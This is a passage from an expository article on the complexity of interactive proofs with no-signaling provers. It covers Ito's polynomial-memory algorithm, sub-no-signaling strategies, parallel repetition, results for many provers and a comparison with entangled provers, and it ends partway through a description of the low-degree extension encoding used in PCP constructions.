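so the provers win both or lose both. The condition fails when all four questions are 0, and when one copy has the questions $(0,1)$ and the other $(1,0)$. That is three of the nine equally likely combinations, so the provers still win with probability 2/3. More copies do eventually help. Lancien and Winter (2015), in *Parallel repetition and concentration for (sub-)no-signalling games*, credit Thomas Holenstein with proving that the value of any two-prover game that no-signaling provers cannot always win falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

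### Ito's algorithm

A protocol with messages of $\ell$ bits gives a table with $2^{4\ell}$ entries. If $\ell$ is polynomial in the length of the input, solving the program directly takes exponential time, and writing it down takes exponential memory. Ito showed that polynomial memory is enough to approximate the value for two provers. His method transforms the program into one with only nonnegative numbers, because fast parallel algorithms exist for programs of that kind.

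He first replaces the marginal equalities with inequalities:

$$\sum_b p(a,b \mid x,y) \le p_1(a \mid x), \qquad \sum_a p(a,b \mid x,y) \le p_2(b \mid y).$$

The marginals $p_1$ and $p_2$ must still sum to 1, but a row of the table may now sum to less, so in effect the provers may sometimes abort and lose. With two provers, this relaxation never raises the value, even though they could abort on exactly the questions where an answer would carry a signal, because they can replace every abort with suitable answers.

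To see how, fix a question pair and record how far each answer falls short of its marginal:

$$s(a) = p_1(a \mid x) - \sum_b p(a,b \mid x,y), \qquad t(b) = p_2(b \mid y) - \sum_a p(a,b \mid x,y).$$

Neither shortfall is ever negative, and both sum to $F$, the probability of aborting. If $F$ is positive, we add $s(a)\,t(b)/F$ to each entry. Summing these additions over $b$ gives $s(a)$, the amount missing from the first prover's marginal, and summing over $a$ gives $t(b)$, the amount missing from the second's.

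For example, suppose the provers give the answers $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ with probability 0.3 each and abort otherwise. Let the first prover's marginal be 0.5 for each answer, and let the second's be 0.6 for 0 and 0.4 for 1. The shortfalls are $s = (0.2, 0.2)$ and $t = (0.3, 0.1)$, and $F = 0.4$:

| Answers $(a,b)$ | Before | Added | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| (0,1) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
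| (1,0) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

No entry has decreased, so the probability of acceptance hasn't either, and both marginals are now exact. Doing the same for every question pair turns the relaxed strategy into a no-signaling one that is accepted with at least the same probability.

The relaxation pays off in the dual. An equality in the original program corresponds to a dual variable that may be negative, while an inequality corresponds to one that may not. This is why the credits above are all nonnegative. A credit above 1 is never useful either, because $V$ is at most 1. Ito can therefore substitute $\bar u = 1 - u$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the constraints become

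$$
\begin{aligned}
\bar u_1(x,y,a) + \bar u_2(x,y,b) &\le 2 - V(a,b \mid x,y), \\
z_1(x) + \textstyle\sum_y \pi(x,y)\,\bar u_1(x,y,a) &\ge \pi_1(x), \\
z_2(y) + \textstyle\sum_x \pi(x,y)\,\bar u_2(x,y,b) &\ge \pi_2(y),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\pi_1(x)$ and $\pi_2(y)$ are the probabilities of the individual questions. Every coefficient and every bound is now nonnegative. To test whether the value is at most some number $v_0$, Ito adds the constraint that the $z$ variables sum to at most $v_0$. The result is a mixed packing and covering problem, in which some nonnegative sums must stay below given limits (packing) while others must reach given targets (covering).

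Neal Young published a parallel algorithm for such problems in 2001. For any $\varepsilon$, it either reports correctly that no solution exists or finds an approximate solution, which meets every target and exceeds the limits by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon$. Suppose the value of the game is known to be either at most $v_0$ or at least $v_1$. Ito sets $\varepsilon = (v_1 - v_0)/4$. He then divides each $\bar u$ in the approximate solution by $1+\varepsilon$ and raises each $z$ by $\varepsilon$ times the probability of its question, so that the result satisfies every constraint except the added one. Its total is at most $v_0 + 3\varepsilon$, which is less than $v_1$. The value is therefore at most $v_0$ if Young's algorithm finds an approximate solution, and at least $v_1$ if it reports that no solution exists. A binary search then approximates the value to any desired accuracy.

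With enough processors, Young's algorithm runs in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and in the logarithm of the program's size. For an exponentially large game whose gap is not too small, that means polynomial time on exponentially many processors. One machine can simulate such a computation in polynomial memory, though very slowly, by a method that Allan Borodin published in 1977. The machine finds one processor's result by recomputing the earlier results on which that result depends, storing only the chain of steps it is currently following. It doesn't need to store the game, because it can recompute any $\pi(x,y)$ or $V(a,b \mid x,y)$ when needed by running the verifier on every possible outcome of its coin tosses. Two no-signaling provers can therefore prove nothing outside PSPACE.

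### Three provers and the freedom to abort

Ito could not extend the first step, from equalities to inequalities, to three provers. Lancien and Winter later gave the relaxed strategies a name, sub-no-signaling. The provers may abort, and for every group $G$ of provers and every list of questions $q_G$ to its members there must be a fixed probability distribution $S_{G,q_G}$ such that

$$\Pr[a_G = \alpha \mid q] \le S_{G,q_G}(\alpha) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ and every } q \text{ that contains } q_G.$$

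If the provers never abort, the inequalities become equalities and the strategy is no-signaling.

Lancien and Winter use the anti-correlation game to show the difference. The verifier sends question 1 to two of three provers, chosen at random, and question 0 to the third. It accepts if the two provers who received 1 give different one-bit answers. Sub-no-signaling provers can always win. On the three question lists that the verifier uses, the provers who received 1 answer with opposite random bits, and the third answers with an independent random bit. On the list $(1,1,1)$, which the verifier never uses, they always abort.

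No-signaling provers must also have an answer to $(1,1,1)$, and any two of them must answer there with the same joint distribution as when only those two receive 1. Three bits cannot all differ, so at most two of the three pairs can disagree in any round on $(1,1,1)$. The three pairs' probabilities of disagreement therefore sum to at most 2, and the provers win with probability at most 2/3. They reach 2/3 if the first always answers 0 and the other two always answer 1.

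This also shows why the filling-in construction fails with three provers. For two provers, it needs a joint distribution with two given marginals, and the product of those marginals always works. With three, it would need a joint distribution in which each overlapping pair has a given distribution, and such a joint distribution may not exist.

The difference matters in practice for a verifier that relies on repetition. Holmgren and Yang's *(A Counterexample to) Parallel Repetition for Non-Signaling Multi-Player Games* gives a three-prover game whose no-signaling value stays at 2/3 however many copies the verifier plays at once. The no-signaling value of the anti-correlation game also does not fall with repetition. *Parallel Repetition For All 3-Player Games Over Binary Alphabet* (2022) proves that the game's value for local provers falls exponentially to 0.

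Another theorem of Holmgren and Yang explains why the no-signaling value of the repeated anti-correlation game never approaches 0. It concerns strategies that satisfy the no-signaling condition only on question lists the verifier might send. For $k$ provers, there is a positive constant $\alpha_k$, independent of the game, such that if a strategy of this kind wins a game with probability $w$, some fully no-signaling strategy wins it with probability at least $\alpha_k w$. In the anti-correlation game, answering with opposite random bits is such a strategy and wins every copy, so no-signaling provers can win any number of copies with probability at least $\alpha_3$. In general, the no-signaling value falls exponentially under repetition exactly when the sub-no-signaling value is below 1.

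### Converting sub-no-signaling strategies

The sub-no-signaling value is still easy to compute. Holden and Kalai extend Ito's remaining steps to $k$ provers, with a separate set of credits for each group, and approximate this value in memory polynomial in the message length, $2^k$ and the inverse of the permitted error. Relating this value to the no-signaling value is harder.

Lancien and Winter gave a partial answer for games in which every possible list of questions has positive probability. If the sub-no-signaling value of such a game is at least $1-\varepsilon$, its no-signaling value is at least $1-(\Gamma+1)\varepsilon$, where $\Gamma$ depends only on the distribution of questions. But Holden and Kalai note that $\Gamma$ may be exponential in the total length of the messages. They prove a bound for all games that depends only on the number of provers, $k$. For some constants $c$ and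 $d$, if sub-no-signaling provers can win with probability at least $1 - 2^{-ck^2}$, then no-signaling provers can win with probability at least $2^{-dk^2}$.

The proof starts from a sub-no-signaling strategy. It lowers the probability that a group of provers gives a particular answer wherever that probability exceeds its average over the questions to the other provers. It then lowers more probabilities to make the distributions for larger and smaller groups compatible. Next it sets aside the question lists on which the provers now abort often, and rescales the rest so that a group's chance of aborting depends only on its size. The provers still sometimes abort, so the construction must then replace the aborts with answers.

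Holden and Kalai do this with partial answers, in which some provers reply normally and the others give a placeholder that the verifier rejects. An inclusion–exclusion formula gives the probability each partial answer needs to make every group's marginal exactly right. To avoid negative probabilities, they must first shrink the distribution of every group of size $m$ by a factor of $k^{2m}$, which removes most of the chance of winning. The result is no-signaling on the question lists that remain. The theorem of Holmgren and Yang extends it to all lists, but reduces the chance of winning by a further factor of up to $2^{O(k^2)}$.

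Some loss is unavoidable, since the value of the anti-correlation game drops from 1 to 2/3. Holden and Kalai see no reason to think the loss must be as large as theirs, but they leave the question open. Their bound is enough to analyse games that no-signaling provers almost never win. If the no-signaling value is below $2^{-dk^2}$, the sub-no-signaling value must be below $1 - 2^{-ck^2}$, and an algorithm can detect that gap using memory polynomial in the message length and $2^{k^2}$. The memory remains polynomial in the input length $n$ for up to about $\sqrt{\log n}$ provers. If the no-signaling value is above the threshold, the sub-no-signaling value may be 1, the same as for a game that no-signaling provers can always win.

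### Hardness when the polytope is fixed in advance

Researchers in optimisation study essentially the same linear program under another name. In *Toward Probabilistic Checking against Non-Signaling Strategies with Constant Locality*, Jahanara, Koroth and Shinkar (2020) consider a written proof that answers up to $k$ queries at a time. Each set of queries has its own distribution over answers, and the distributions for any two sets must agree on the queries they share. These families of distributions are exactly the solutions allowed by level $k$ of the Sherali–Adams hierarchy, a sequence of ever tighter linear programs for approximating hard combinatorial problems. If $k$ is as large as the whole proof, the solution is an ordinary probability distribution over written proofs. A smaller $k$ imposes fewer constraints, which gives a cheating prover more freedom.

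For many provers, an algorithm that uses as little memory as Ito's is unlikely to exist. Linear programming in general is P-complete, even approximately, which means that a translation using very little memory can turn any problem solvable in polynomial time into a linear program. A small-memory algorithm for linear programming would therefore give one for every such problem, which most researchers consider implausible. Special cases can be much easier, and in 1993 Michael Luby and Noam Nisan gave an approximation algorithm that needs only polylogarithmic memory when all variables and coefficients are nonnegative.

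Kalai, Raz and Regev, in *On the Space Complexity of Linear Programming with Preprocessing*, asked whether linear programming becomes easier if the constraints are fixed in advance and only the objective varies. An algorithm could then use unlimited time and memory to study the polytope, the region the constraints define, before seeing the objective. They proved that finding the maximum remains P-complete. Their fixed polytope contains every inequality that might be needed, each with an extra variable that can loosen it. The objective imposes a huge penalty for loosening the inequalities that matter for the current input and none for loosening the others, so the others effectively don't apply.

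Approximating the maximum needs a different argument. If the objective can be negative, rescaling and shifting it can stretch a tiny gap between two possible maxima into a large one, so approximating the maximum within a factor means little. Kalai and colleagues therefore require the variables and the objective's coefficients to be nonnegative. Their polytope is the set of all no-signaling strategies for a given number of provers and given message lengths. This set does not depend on the statement being proved, which affects only the verifier's questions and acceptance rule, and both of these appear only in the objective.

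A proof system by Kalai, Raz and Rothblum covers every problem solvable in polynomial time, using polylogarithmically many provers and messages of polylogarithmic length. If the statement being proved is true, the maximum acceptance probability over the polytope of no-signaling strategies is 1, and if it is false, the maximum is below $2^{-\mathrm{polylog}(n)}$. Even a very crude approximation of the maximum would distinguish the two cases, so an algorithm that could compute such an approximation in polylogarithmic memory would solve every polynomial-time problem in polylogarithmic memory. For two provers, by contrast, Ito's algorithm approximates the maximum to within any constant error in memory polylogarithmic in the size of the game.

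## What can be verified when provers are only forbidden to signal?

With two or more no-signaling provers, a verifier can check every problem in PSPACE but none outside EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. A proof system's position within this range depends on the number of provers and how reliably the verifier must tell true statements from false ones.

The upper limit follows from the linear program for the best no-signaling strategy. If the verifier exchanges $\ell$-bit messages with $k$ provers, the provers' table has $2^{2k\ell}$ entries. This is at most exponential in the input length $n$, because the verifier runs in polynomial time and so $k$ and $\ell$ are at most polynomial in $n$. A computer can therefore find the exact value of the game in exponential time and compare it with the verifier's threshold. Ito credits this observation to Daniel Preda.

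Local provers can prove everything in NEXP. If no-signaling provers could too, the same algorithm would solve every NEXP problem in exponential time, and EXP would equal NEXP. Most complexity theorists doubt this, though nobody has ruled it out. The difficulty with no-signaling provers is that a NEXP proof has to show that a single enormous solution exists. Local provers must answer from a fixed table, which can serve as that solution. No-signaling provers can give answers that look right for every pair of questions even when no table could produce them, as when they appear to colour the triangle properly with two colours.

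### Two provers in place of a long conversation

A single prover can prove everything in PSPACE, but it needs many rounds. One round is not enough unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes most researchers believe are distinct, collapses to its second level. Cai, Condon and Lipton showed in 1994 that one round is enough with two local provers. Ito, Kobayashi and Matsumoto (2008), in *Oracularization and Two-Prover One-Round Interactive Proofs against Nonlocal Strategies*, proved that the same protocol is sound against no-signaling provers.

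The protocol starts from a single-prover proof with $r$ rounds in which each question is simply a string of random coin tosses. Such questions don't depend on earlier answers, so the verifier can draw them all in advance:

1. The verifier draws the questions $q_1, \dots, q_r$ and a random number $j$ between 1 and $r$.
2. It sends all $r$ questions to the first prover, who returns $r$ answers.
3. It sends only $q_1, \dots, q_j$ to the second prover, who returns $j$ answers.
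4. It accepts if the first prover's answers would have convinced the original verifier and the second prover's answers match the first $j$ of them.

The protocol needs the second prover because a prover who sees every question at once can fit its early answers to later questions. Suppose that in the original conversation the prover names a bit, the verifier then tosses a coin, and the prover wins if the two match. It wins half the time. In the new protocol, the first prover sees the coin and can always name it. But when $j=1$, the second prover must name the same bit without seeing the coin. Let $p$ be its probability of naming 0, which cannot depend on the coin if the provers are no-signaling. The provers pass with probability at most $p$ when the coin shows 0 and at most $1-p$ when it shows 1, so they pass at most half the time. When $j=2$, both provers see the coin and can always pass,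 so overall they pass with probability at most 3/4.

In general, if a lone prover wins the original conversation with probability at most $w$, Ito and colleagues show that no-signaling provers win the new game with probability at most

$$1 - \frac{1-w}{3r}.$$

The proof turns any two no-signaling provers into a single prover for the original conversation. In round $j$, the single prover has received $q_1, \dots, q_j$ and has already given $j-1$ answers. It repeatedly samples the second prover's answers to these $j$ questions until the first $j-1$ match the answers it has already given, then gives the last one. This works because the distribution of the second prover's answers depends only on the questions that prover receives.

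Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the two provers fail, and let $p_j$ be the probability of winning the original conversation if the first $j$ answers come from a single sample and the lone prover gives the rest one at a time. Then $p_1$ is the lone prover's chance of winning, so $p_1 \le w$. Similarly, $p_r$ is the chance that the second prover's answers are acceptable when it sees all $r$ questions. The verifier sends it all $r$ questions with probability $1/r$, so when this happens the provers fail with probability at most $r\varepsilon$, and $p_r \ge 1 - r\varepsilon$.

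It remains to show that $p_1$ and $p_r$ are close. Write $d_j$ for the probability that the provers' answers disagree when the second prover receives $j$ questions. The first prover's answers have the same distribution whatever $j$ is, and the second prover's must nearly match them, so seeing one more question can hardly change the second prover's earlier answers. Each step from $p_{j-1}$ to $p_j$ therefore changes the chance of winning by at most $d_{j-1} + d_j$. The steps together change it by at most $2(d_1 + \dots + d_r)$, which is at most $2r\varepsilon$. Hence

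$$1 - r\varepsilon \;\le\; p_r \;\le\; p_1 + 2r\varepsilon \;\le\; w + 2r\varepsilon,$$

and so $\varepsilon \ge (1-w)/3r$.

Kempe, Kobayashi and colleagues had earlier proved a similar bound for entangled provers. Their proof uses the quantum state that remains after each measurement. No-signaling provers have no such state, so the lone prover samples anew in every round. Ito considers the newer proof somewhat simpler, although it covers more strategies.

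In the other direction, Ito's polynomial-memory algorithm shows that two no-signaling provers can prove nothing outside PSPACE in one round, provided the verifier's chances of accepting true and false statements differ by at least an inverse polynomial. Together, the two results give $\mathrm{MIP}^{\mathrm{ns}}(2,1) = \mathrm{PSPACE}$, for two provers and one round. The second prover therefore lets the verifier use one round instead of many, but does not let it check anything new. Honest provers need only local strategies. Other two-prover, one-round protocols cover all of NEXP against local provers, but they cannot be sound against no-signaling provers unless PSPACE equals NEXP.

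Ito could not extend the upper bound to two-prover protocols with more than one round. In one round, no credit in the dual program needs to exceed 1. With more rounds, the credits can become exponentially large, so the approximation needs too much memory.

### Reducing the error by repetition

If the original proof accepts false statements with probability at most 1/2, two no-signaling provers can still pass the new test with probability up to $1 - 1/(6r)$. To reduce this error within a single round, the verifier has to play many copies at once. Thomas Holenstein proved in *Parallel repetition* that if two no-signaling provers win a game with probability at most $v$, they win $m$ simultaneous copies with probability at most

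$$\left(1 - \frac{(1-v)^2}{6400}\right)^m.$$

For the Cai–Condon–Lipton protocol, about $160{,}000\,s\,r^2$ copies therefore bring the error below $2^{-s}$. This number is large but polynomial, which is enough for the PSPACE theorem. For the Feige–Fortnow–Lovász game, whose value stays at 2/3 with two copies, the formula guarantees an improvement only after about 23,000 copies.

The main step in Holenstein's proof shows that winning some copies barely helps the provers win a typical remaining one. Unless the provers were already very unlikely to win those copies, conditioning on their win barely changes the distribution of questions in most of the others. Provers in a single game could then behave as if they had won the other copies, and their answers would almost satisfy the no-signaling condition. Holenstein shifts small amounts of probability between answers until both marginals are exactly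 right. No strategy that satisfies the condition exactly wins more often than $v$, so the original provers cannot win the next copy much more often than that.

His bound for local provers is weaker, because it has $(1-v)^3$ in place of $(1-v)^2$ and gets worse as the answers get longer. *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers* (2009) shows that the $(1-v)^2$ in the no-signaling bound cannot in general be replaced with $1-v$, even for games with one-bit answers. That replacement would have reduced the number of copies from about $r^2$ to about $r$.

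With more than two provers, repetition is less dependable. *On the Parallel Repetition of Multi-Player Games* (2013) proves that it works for any number of no-signaling provers if every combination of questions has positive probability. But the rate depends on every detail of the game, so the verifier cannot work out how many copies it needs from the value of one copy alone. The theorem does not apply to the anti-correlation game, which never uses the question list $(1,1,1)$, and Holmgren and Yang showed that repetition can leave a value of 2/3 unchanged. They also found that, with logarithmically many provers, the games covered by earlier repetition theorems cannot be used to prove anything outside PSPACE.

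### From two provers to many

Kalai, Raz and Rothblum (2013), in *How to Delegate Computations*, proved that polynomially many no-signaling provers can reach the upper limit, so they can prove exactly the problems in EXP. For a problem solvable in time $T$, the proof system uses a number of provers polylogarithmic in $T$. The honest provers run in time polynomial in $T$, and the verifier's running time is $n$ times a polylogarithmic function of $T$. When $T$ is exponential in a polynomial of $n$, the number of provers and the verifier's running time are both polynomial in $n$. Before this result, researchers knew only that such provers could prove everything in PSPACE.

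The number of provers thus matters in a way that it does not for local provers, where two can replace many. In the usual conversion to two provers, the verifier sends all the questions to one prover and uses the second to check some of the answers. This fails for the anti-correlation game, which no-signaling provers win with probability at most 2/3. In the converted game, the first prover receives all three questions and the second receives a random subset of them. The first prover gives opposite random bits for the two questions that are 1 and an independent random bit for the other. The second prover gives the same bits for the questions it received. Two questions that are both 1 always get opposite bits, a 1 and a 0 get independent bits, and a single question gets a fair coin. The distribution of the second prover's answers therefore depends only on the questions it received, so the provers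 always win without signaling.

Holden and Kalai showed that the conversion still works when provers are unlikely enough to win the original game. For some constants $c$ and $d$, if $k$ no-signaling provers win with probability at most $2^{-ck^2}$, the two provers in the converted game win with probability at most $1 - 2^{-dk^2}$. To prove this, they use two provers who fail with probability $\varepsilon$ to build a strategy for $k$ provers who are allowed to abort. The $k$ provers simulate the converted game once for each of the $2^k$ subsets of questions, giving the simulated first prover the full list each time. If the verifier would accept every run, they use the first prover's answers from a random run, and otherwise they abort. This strategy is sub-no-signaling and fails with probability at most $2^k\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, Holden and Kalai can turn it into a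 no-signaling strategy that wins more often than the original game allows.

Ito's algorithm can then tell true statements from false ones using memory polynomial in $n$ when the number of provers, $k$, is $O(\sqrt{\log n})$. A verifier with that many no-signaling provers can therefore check only problems in PSPACE if it has negligible error and almost always accepts true statements.

The requirement on the error leaves a gap even for three provers. The threshold $2^{-ck^2}$ is then a constant, and the theorem covers every three-prover proof whose error is below it. It does not rule out a three-prover proof for every problem in EXP that accepts true statements with probability 2/3 and false ones with probability 1/3. With one or two provers, a verifier could make such an error negligible by repeating the proof, but repetition may not help with three. Unless PSPACE equals EXP, no method could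 make the error of such a three-prover proof negligible without adding provers.

Adding provers reduces the error, but too slowly for the theorem to apply. Suppose a three-prover proof always accepted true statements and accepted false ones with probability at most 1/3. If the verifier ran several copies of the proof, each with its own three provers, every new trio would multiply the error by 1/3, because one trio's answers reveal nothing about another's questions. With $k$ provers, the error would be about $2^{-0.53k}$, which for large $k$ is far above $2^{-ck^2}$. To make it negligible, the verifier would need more than $\log n$ provers, well beyond the range that Holden and Kalai cover. Their theorem therefore does not rule out such a three-prover proof.

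Chiesa, Manohar and Shinkar constructed proofs for EXP with a constant number of no-signaling provers, but the questions are exponentially long, so a polynomial-time verifier could not write them down. In 2020 Holden and Kalai listed the power of more than two but fewer than polynomially many provers as an open problem, which their theorem only partly resolves.

### Two provers and a very small gap

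Two no-signaling provers can also prove everything in EXP if the verifier is allowed to accept true statements with only a very slightly higher probability than false ones. *Quantum interactive proofs with weak error bounds* (Ito, Kobayashi and Watrous, 2010) gives such a protocol for computing the value of a logic gate in an exponentially large circuit. A short program describes the circuit by giving the type and inputs of any gate on request, so an input of length $n$ can describe a circuit with $N = 2^n$ gates. Every problem in EXP can be translated into this form.

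The verifier picks two gates independently at random. It asks the first prover for the input values of one gate and the second prover for the value of the other. If both picks are the same gate, the second prover's value must follow from the input values the first prover gave. If the second prover's gate is an input to the first prover's gate, the two provers must agree on its value. If the second prover's gate is the one whose value is in dispute, the second prover must answer 1.

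If no-signaling provers fail with probability below $1/(N^2 3^N)$, they fail on each pair of questions with probability below $3^{-N}$. Ito and colleagues use this to show that the second prover gives the wrong value for gate $i$ with probability below $3^i/3^N$. They prove this gate by gate, starting from the constant gates. A wrong value at one gate requires a wrong value at one of its inputs or a failed test, so the bound on the error probability grows by at most a factor of about three with each gate. At the disputed gate, the error probability is still at most 1/3. The second prover nearly always answers 1 there, so the true value must be 1.

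The error really can build up in this way. Take a circuit with four layers of two gates each. The bottom two gates are the constant 0, and each gate above them is the OR of the two gates in the layer below, so every gate has the value 0. The provers claim that a gate in the top layer has the value 1, and answer as follows:

| Layer of the gate | Chance that the second prover answers 1 | First prover's values for the two inputs |
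| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 1 | (0,1) or (1,0), each with probability 1/2 |
| Third | 1/2 | (0,1) or (1,0), each with probability 1/4; otherwise (0,0) |
| Second | 1/4 | (0,1) or (1,0), each with probability 1/8; otherwise (0,0) |
| Bottom | 1/8 | none |

At every gate above the bottom, the OR of the first prover's two values is 1 with the same probability as the second prover's answer for that gate, and each input value is 1 with the same probability as the second prover's answer for that input. The provers can therefore coordinate their answers to pass every test except the one on the constant gates. The verifier asks both provers about the same constant gate in 2 of the 64 question pairs and catches them there with probability 1/8, so it rejects with probability 1/256 overall. Local provers would fail on at least one of the 64 pairs, so the verifier would reject them with probability at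 least 1/64. Each further layer halves the chance of catching the no-signaling provers in the test on the constant gates, so this chance is doubly exponentially small in a circuit with exponentially many layers.

The protocol needs too many repetitions to catch a lie for any client to use it, but it shows that any proof of the PSPACE limit for two provers has to assume something about the size of the gap, unless PSPACE equals EXP. Ito, Kobayashi and Watrous then converted the protocol into a single-prover proof for EXP with quantum messages. They do not know whether an exponentially small gap would be enough for this proof. Very small gaps don't make an ordinary single-prover proof more powerful, because if its verifier tosses $m$ coins, the best chance of acceptance is always a multiple of $2^{-m}$, and a computer with polynomial memory can calculate it exactly.

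### Two teams on opposite sides

In all of these proofs, the provers want the verifier to accept. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) adds a second team of two provers who try to make the verifier reject. Each team may use any no-signaling strategy, and the verifier asks each of the four provers one question. Gutoski proved that the verifier can again decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, so adding an opposing team doesn't let it decide more. Limiting what teammates can tell each other doesn't help either. If they could talk freely, each team would act as a single prover, and Feige and Kilian had already shown that one round with two opposing provers also gives PSPACE.

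Ito's method is unlikely to cover this case, because the linear program for two opposing teams does not seem to have the packing and covering form that his algorithm needs. Gutoski instead uses a procedure that repeatedly moves probability towards answers that have done well against the other team. On its own, this procedure would find signaling strategies, so he adds a penalty large enough that signaling gives no advantage. He then shows how to turn a nearly optimal strategy for the penalised game into a nearly optimal no-signaling one. The procedure needs few parallel steps, so one machine can run it in polynomial memory.

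### Why entangled provers can prove more

In 2020, Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved that entangled provers can prove every problem in RE, a result written MIP* = RE. RE is the class of problems for which a computer can confirm every "yes" answer but may run forever when the answer is "no". It includes the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve. Entangled strategies lie between local and no-signaling ones, but the power of entangled provers does not lie between NEXP and EXP, the classes for local and no-signaling provers. It exceeds both.

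This is because entanglement also helps honest provers. A verifier can use tests related to the CHSH game to check that the provers share a particular entangled state and measure it in a particular way. It can then have them use that state to generate and check questions too long for the verifier to handle. Honest no-signaling provers have even more freedom, but a computer can always find their best strategy by linear programming. No algorithm can do the same for entangled provers, because there is no computable limit on how much entanglement a good strategy may need.

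| Provers | Number | Conditions | What they can prove | Year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single prover | 1 | many rounds | PSPACE | 1992 |
| Local | 2 or more | | NEXP | 1991 |
| Entangled | 2 or more | | RE | 2020 |
| No-signaling | 2 | one round, gap at least an inverse polynomial | PSPACE | 2009 |
| No-signaling | 2 | one round, doubly exponentially small gap | EXP | 2010 |
| No-signaling | $O(\sqrt{\log n})$ | one round, negligible error | PSPACE | 2020 |
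| No-signaling | 3 | one round, error 1/3 | at least PSPACE, at most EXP | open in 2020 |
| No-signaling | polynomially many | one round | EXP | 2013 |
| Two opposing no-signaling teams | 2 per team | one round, gap at least an inverse polynomial | PSPACE | 2010 |

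## How can a proof be built to resist provers who coordinate without signaling?

Kalai and colleagues made only small changes to PCPs used since the early 1990s to build a construction that lets polynomially many no-signaling provers prove everything in EXP. Most of their work went into showing that the construction is sound, because the usual argument starts from a fixed written proof, which no-signaling provers need not have.

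### A proof with no fixed text

In the usual analysis of a PCP, a cheating prover writes down a string, possibly at random, before the verifier decides which positions to read. Suppose a correct proof must satisfy $N$ constraints, and the string violates each one with probability at most $1/N^2$. Then the chance that it violates any of them is at most $1/N$, so the string is a correct proof with probability at least $1 - 1/N$.

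Kalai and colleagues model a no-signaling prover as a family of distributions, with one distribution $A_Q$ over the answers for every set $Q of at most $K$ places, where $K$ is the locality. Any two of these distributions must agree on the places their sets share. The same families solve the Sherali–Adams linear programs.

In the triangle game, the corners A, B and C can serve as three places in a proof. If $K = 2$, the prover can give every pair of corners random but opposite colours. If $K = 3$, it needs a distribution over colourings of the whole triangle, and every such colouring gives both ends of some edge the same colour.

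When the constraints together involve more than $K$ places, no single distribution covers all the places, so the event that every constraint holds has no probability. One can still add up the constraints' failure probabilities, but the sum doesn't bound anything. As Kalai and colleagues put it, "there is no PCP in the sky". They have to work out whether the final result is correct from distributions over small, overlapping sets of places.

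### Writing a computation as a polynomial

For a computation that takes $T$ steps and uses memory $S$, the construction starts with a circuit of about $T$ layers, each with about $S$ gates. It has $N$ wires in total, where $N$ is roughly $TS$, numbered so that every gate comes after its inputs. A circuit with two inputs and two gates is enough to show the idea:

$$w_1 = 0, \quad w_2 = 1, \quad w_3 = w_1 \vee w_2 = 1, \quad w_4 = w_1 \wedge w_3 = 0.$$

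A cheating prover wants the verifier to believe that the output $w_4$ is 1.

If the proof were just a list of the wires' values, a verifier reading a few places would probably miss a single false value. The proof therefore encodes the list as a low-degree extension. Take a finite field $F$, which is a finite set of numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the integers modulo a prime. Choose a small subset $H$ of $F$ and a dimension $m$ with $|H|^m = N$, and assign each wire to a point $i$ of the grid $H^m$. The low-degree extension is the only polynomial in $m$ variables that has degree at most $|H|-1$ in each variable and equals the wire's value at every grid point:

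$$X(z) = \sum_{i \in H^m} w_i \prod_{j=1}^{m} \prod_{h \in H \setminus \{i_j\}} \frac{z_j - h}{i_j - h}.$$

The proof lists $X(z)$ for every point $z$ in $F^m$, including those outside the grid.

For the four wires above, take the integers modulo 5, $H = \{0,1\}$ and $m = 2$, and put the wires at $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in that order. The formula gives $X = z_1 + z_2 - 2z_1z_2$, with these values:

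| | $z_2=0$ | $z_2=1$ | $z_2=2$ | $z_2=3$ | $z_2=4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $z_1=0$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| $z_1=1$ | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| $z_1=2$ | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| $z_1=3$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $z_1=4$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The four entries at the top left are the wires. If the prover changes $w_4$ to 1 and recomputes the extension, the polynomial becomes $z_1 + z_2 - z_1z_2$, which differs from the old one wherever neither coordinate is 0. One false bit out of four changes 16 of the 25 entries. If the prover instead changes a few entries without recomputing the extension, the entries no longer follow a low-degree polynomial in one variable along every straight line, which the verifier can test.

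In the real construction, $H$ has $\log N$ elements, $m$ is $\log N/\log\log N$, and the field has about $(\log N)^{10}$ elements. The extension is then only polynomially longer than the list of wires.

### What the verifier checks

The proof must also show that the encoded values obey the rules of the circuit. Each gate gives four clauses, one for each combination of input values. For the last gate of the example, one clause requires that if $w_1 = 0$ and $w_3 = 1$, then $w_4 = 0$. In other words, $w_1 = 1$ or $w_3 = 0$ or $w_4 = 0$, which holds exactly when

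$$(w_1 - 1)(w_3 - 0)(w_4 - 0) = 0.$$

The true values give 0, and the false claim $w_4 = 1$ gives $-1$. Further clauses fix the input values, and one more requires the output to be 1.

Let $\hat\varphi$ be the low-degree extension of the function that is 1 on clauses in this list and 0 on all others. The proof contains a second polynomial,

$$P_0(i_1,i_2,i_3,b_1,b_2,b_3) = \hat\varphi(i_1,i_2,i_3,b_1,b_2,b_3)\,(X(i_1)-b_1)(X(i_2)-b_2)(X(i_3)-b_3),$$

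which is 0 at every grid point if all the clauses hold. The grid has more than $N^3$ points, so the verifier can't test them all, and a random sample would almost certainly miss a single violated clause. The proof therefore includes a sequence of further polynomials $P_1, P_2, \dots$, each of which deals with one more coordinate. The first is

$$P_1(z_1, z_2, \dots) = \sum_{h \in H} P_0(h, z_2, \dots)\, z_1^h,$$

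where each $h$ used as an exponent stands for an ordinary whole number. The values of $P_0$ have become the coefficients of a polynomial in $z_1$, which is zero everywhere only if all its coefficients are zero. After one such step for each coordinate, the last polynomial should be 0 at every point, whereas a single violated clause would make it nonzero at most points.

The verifier runs three kinds of test:

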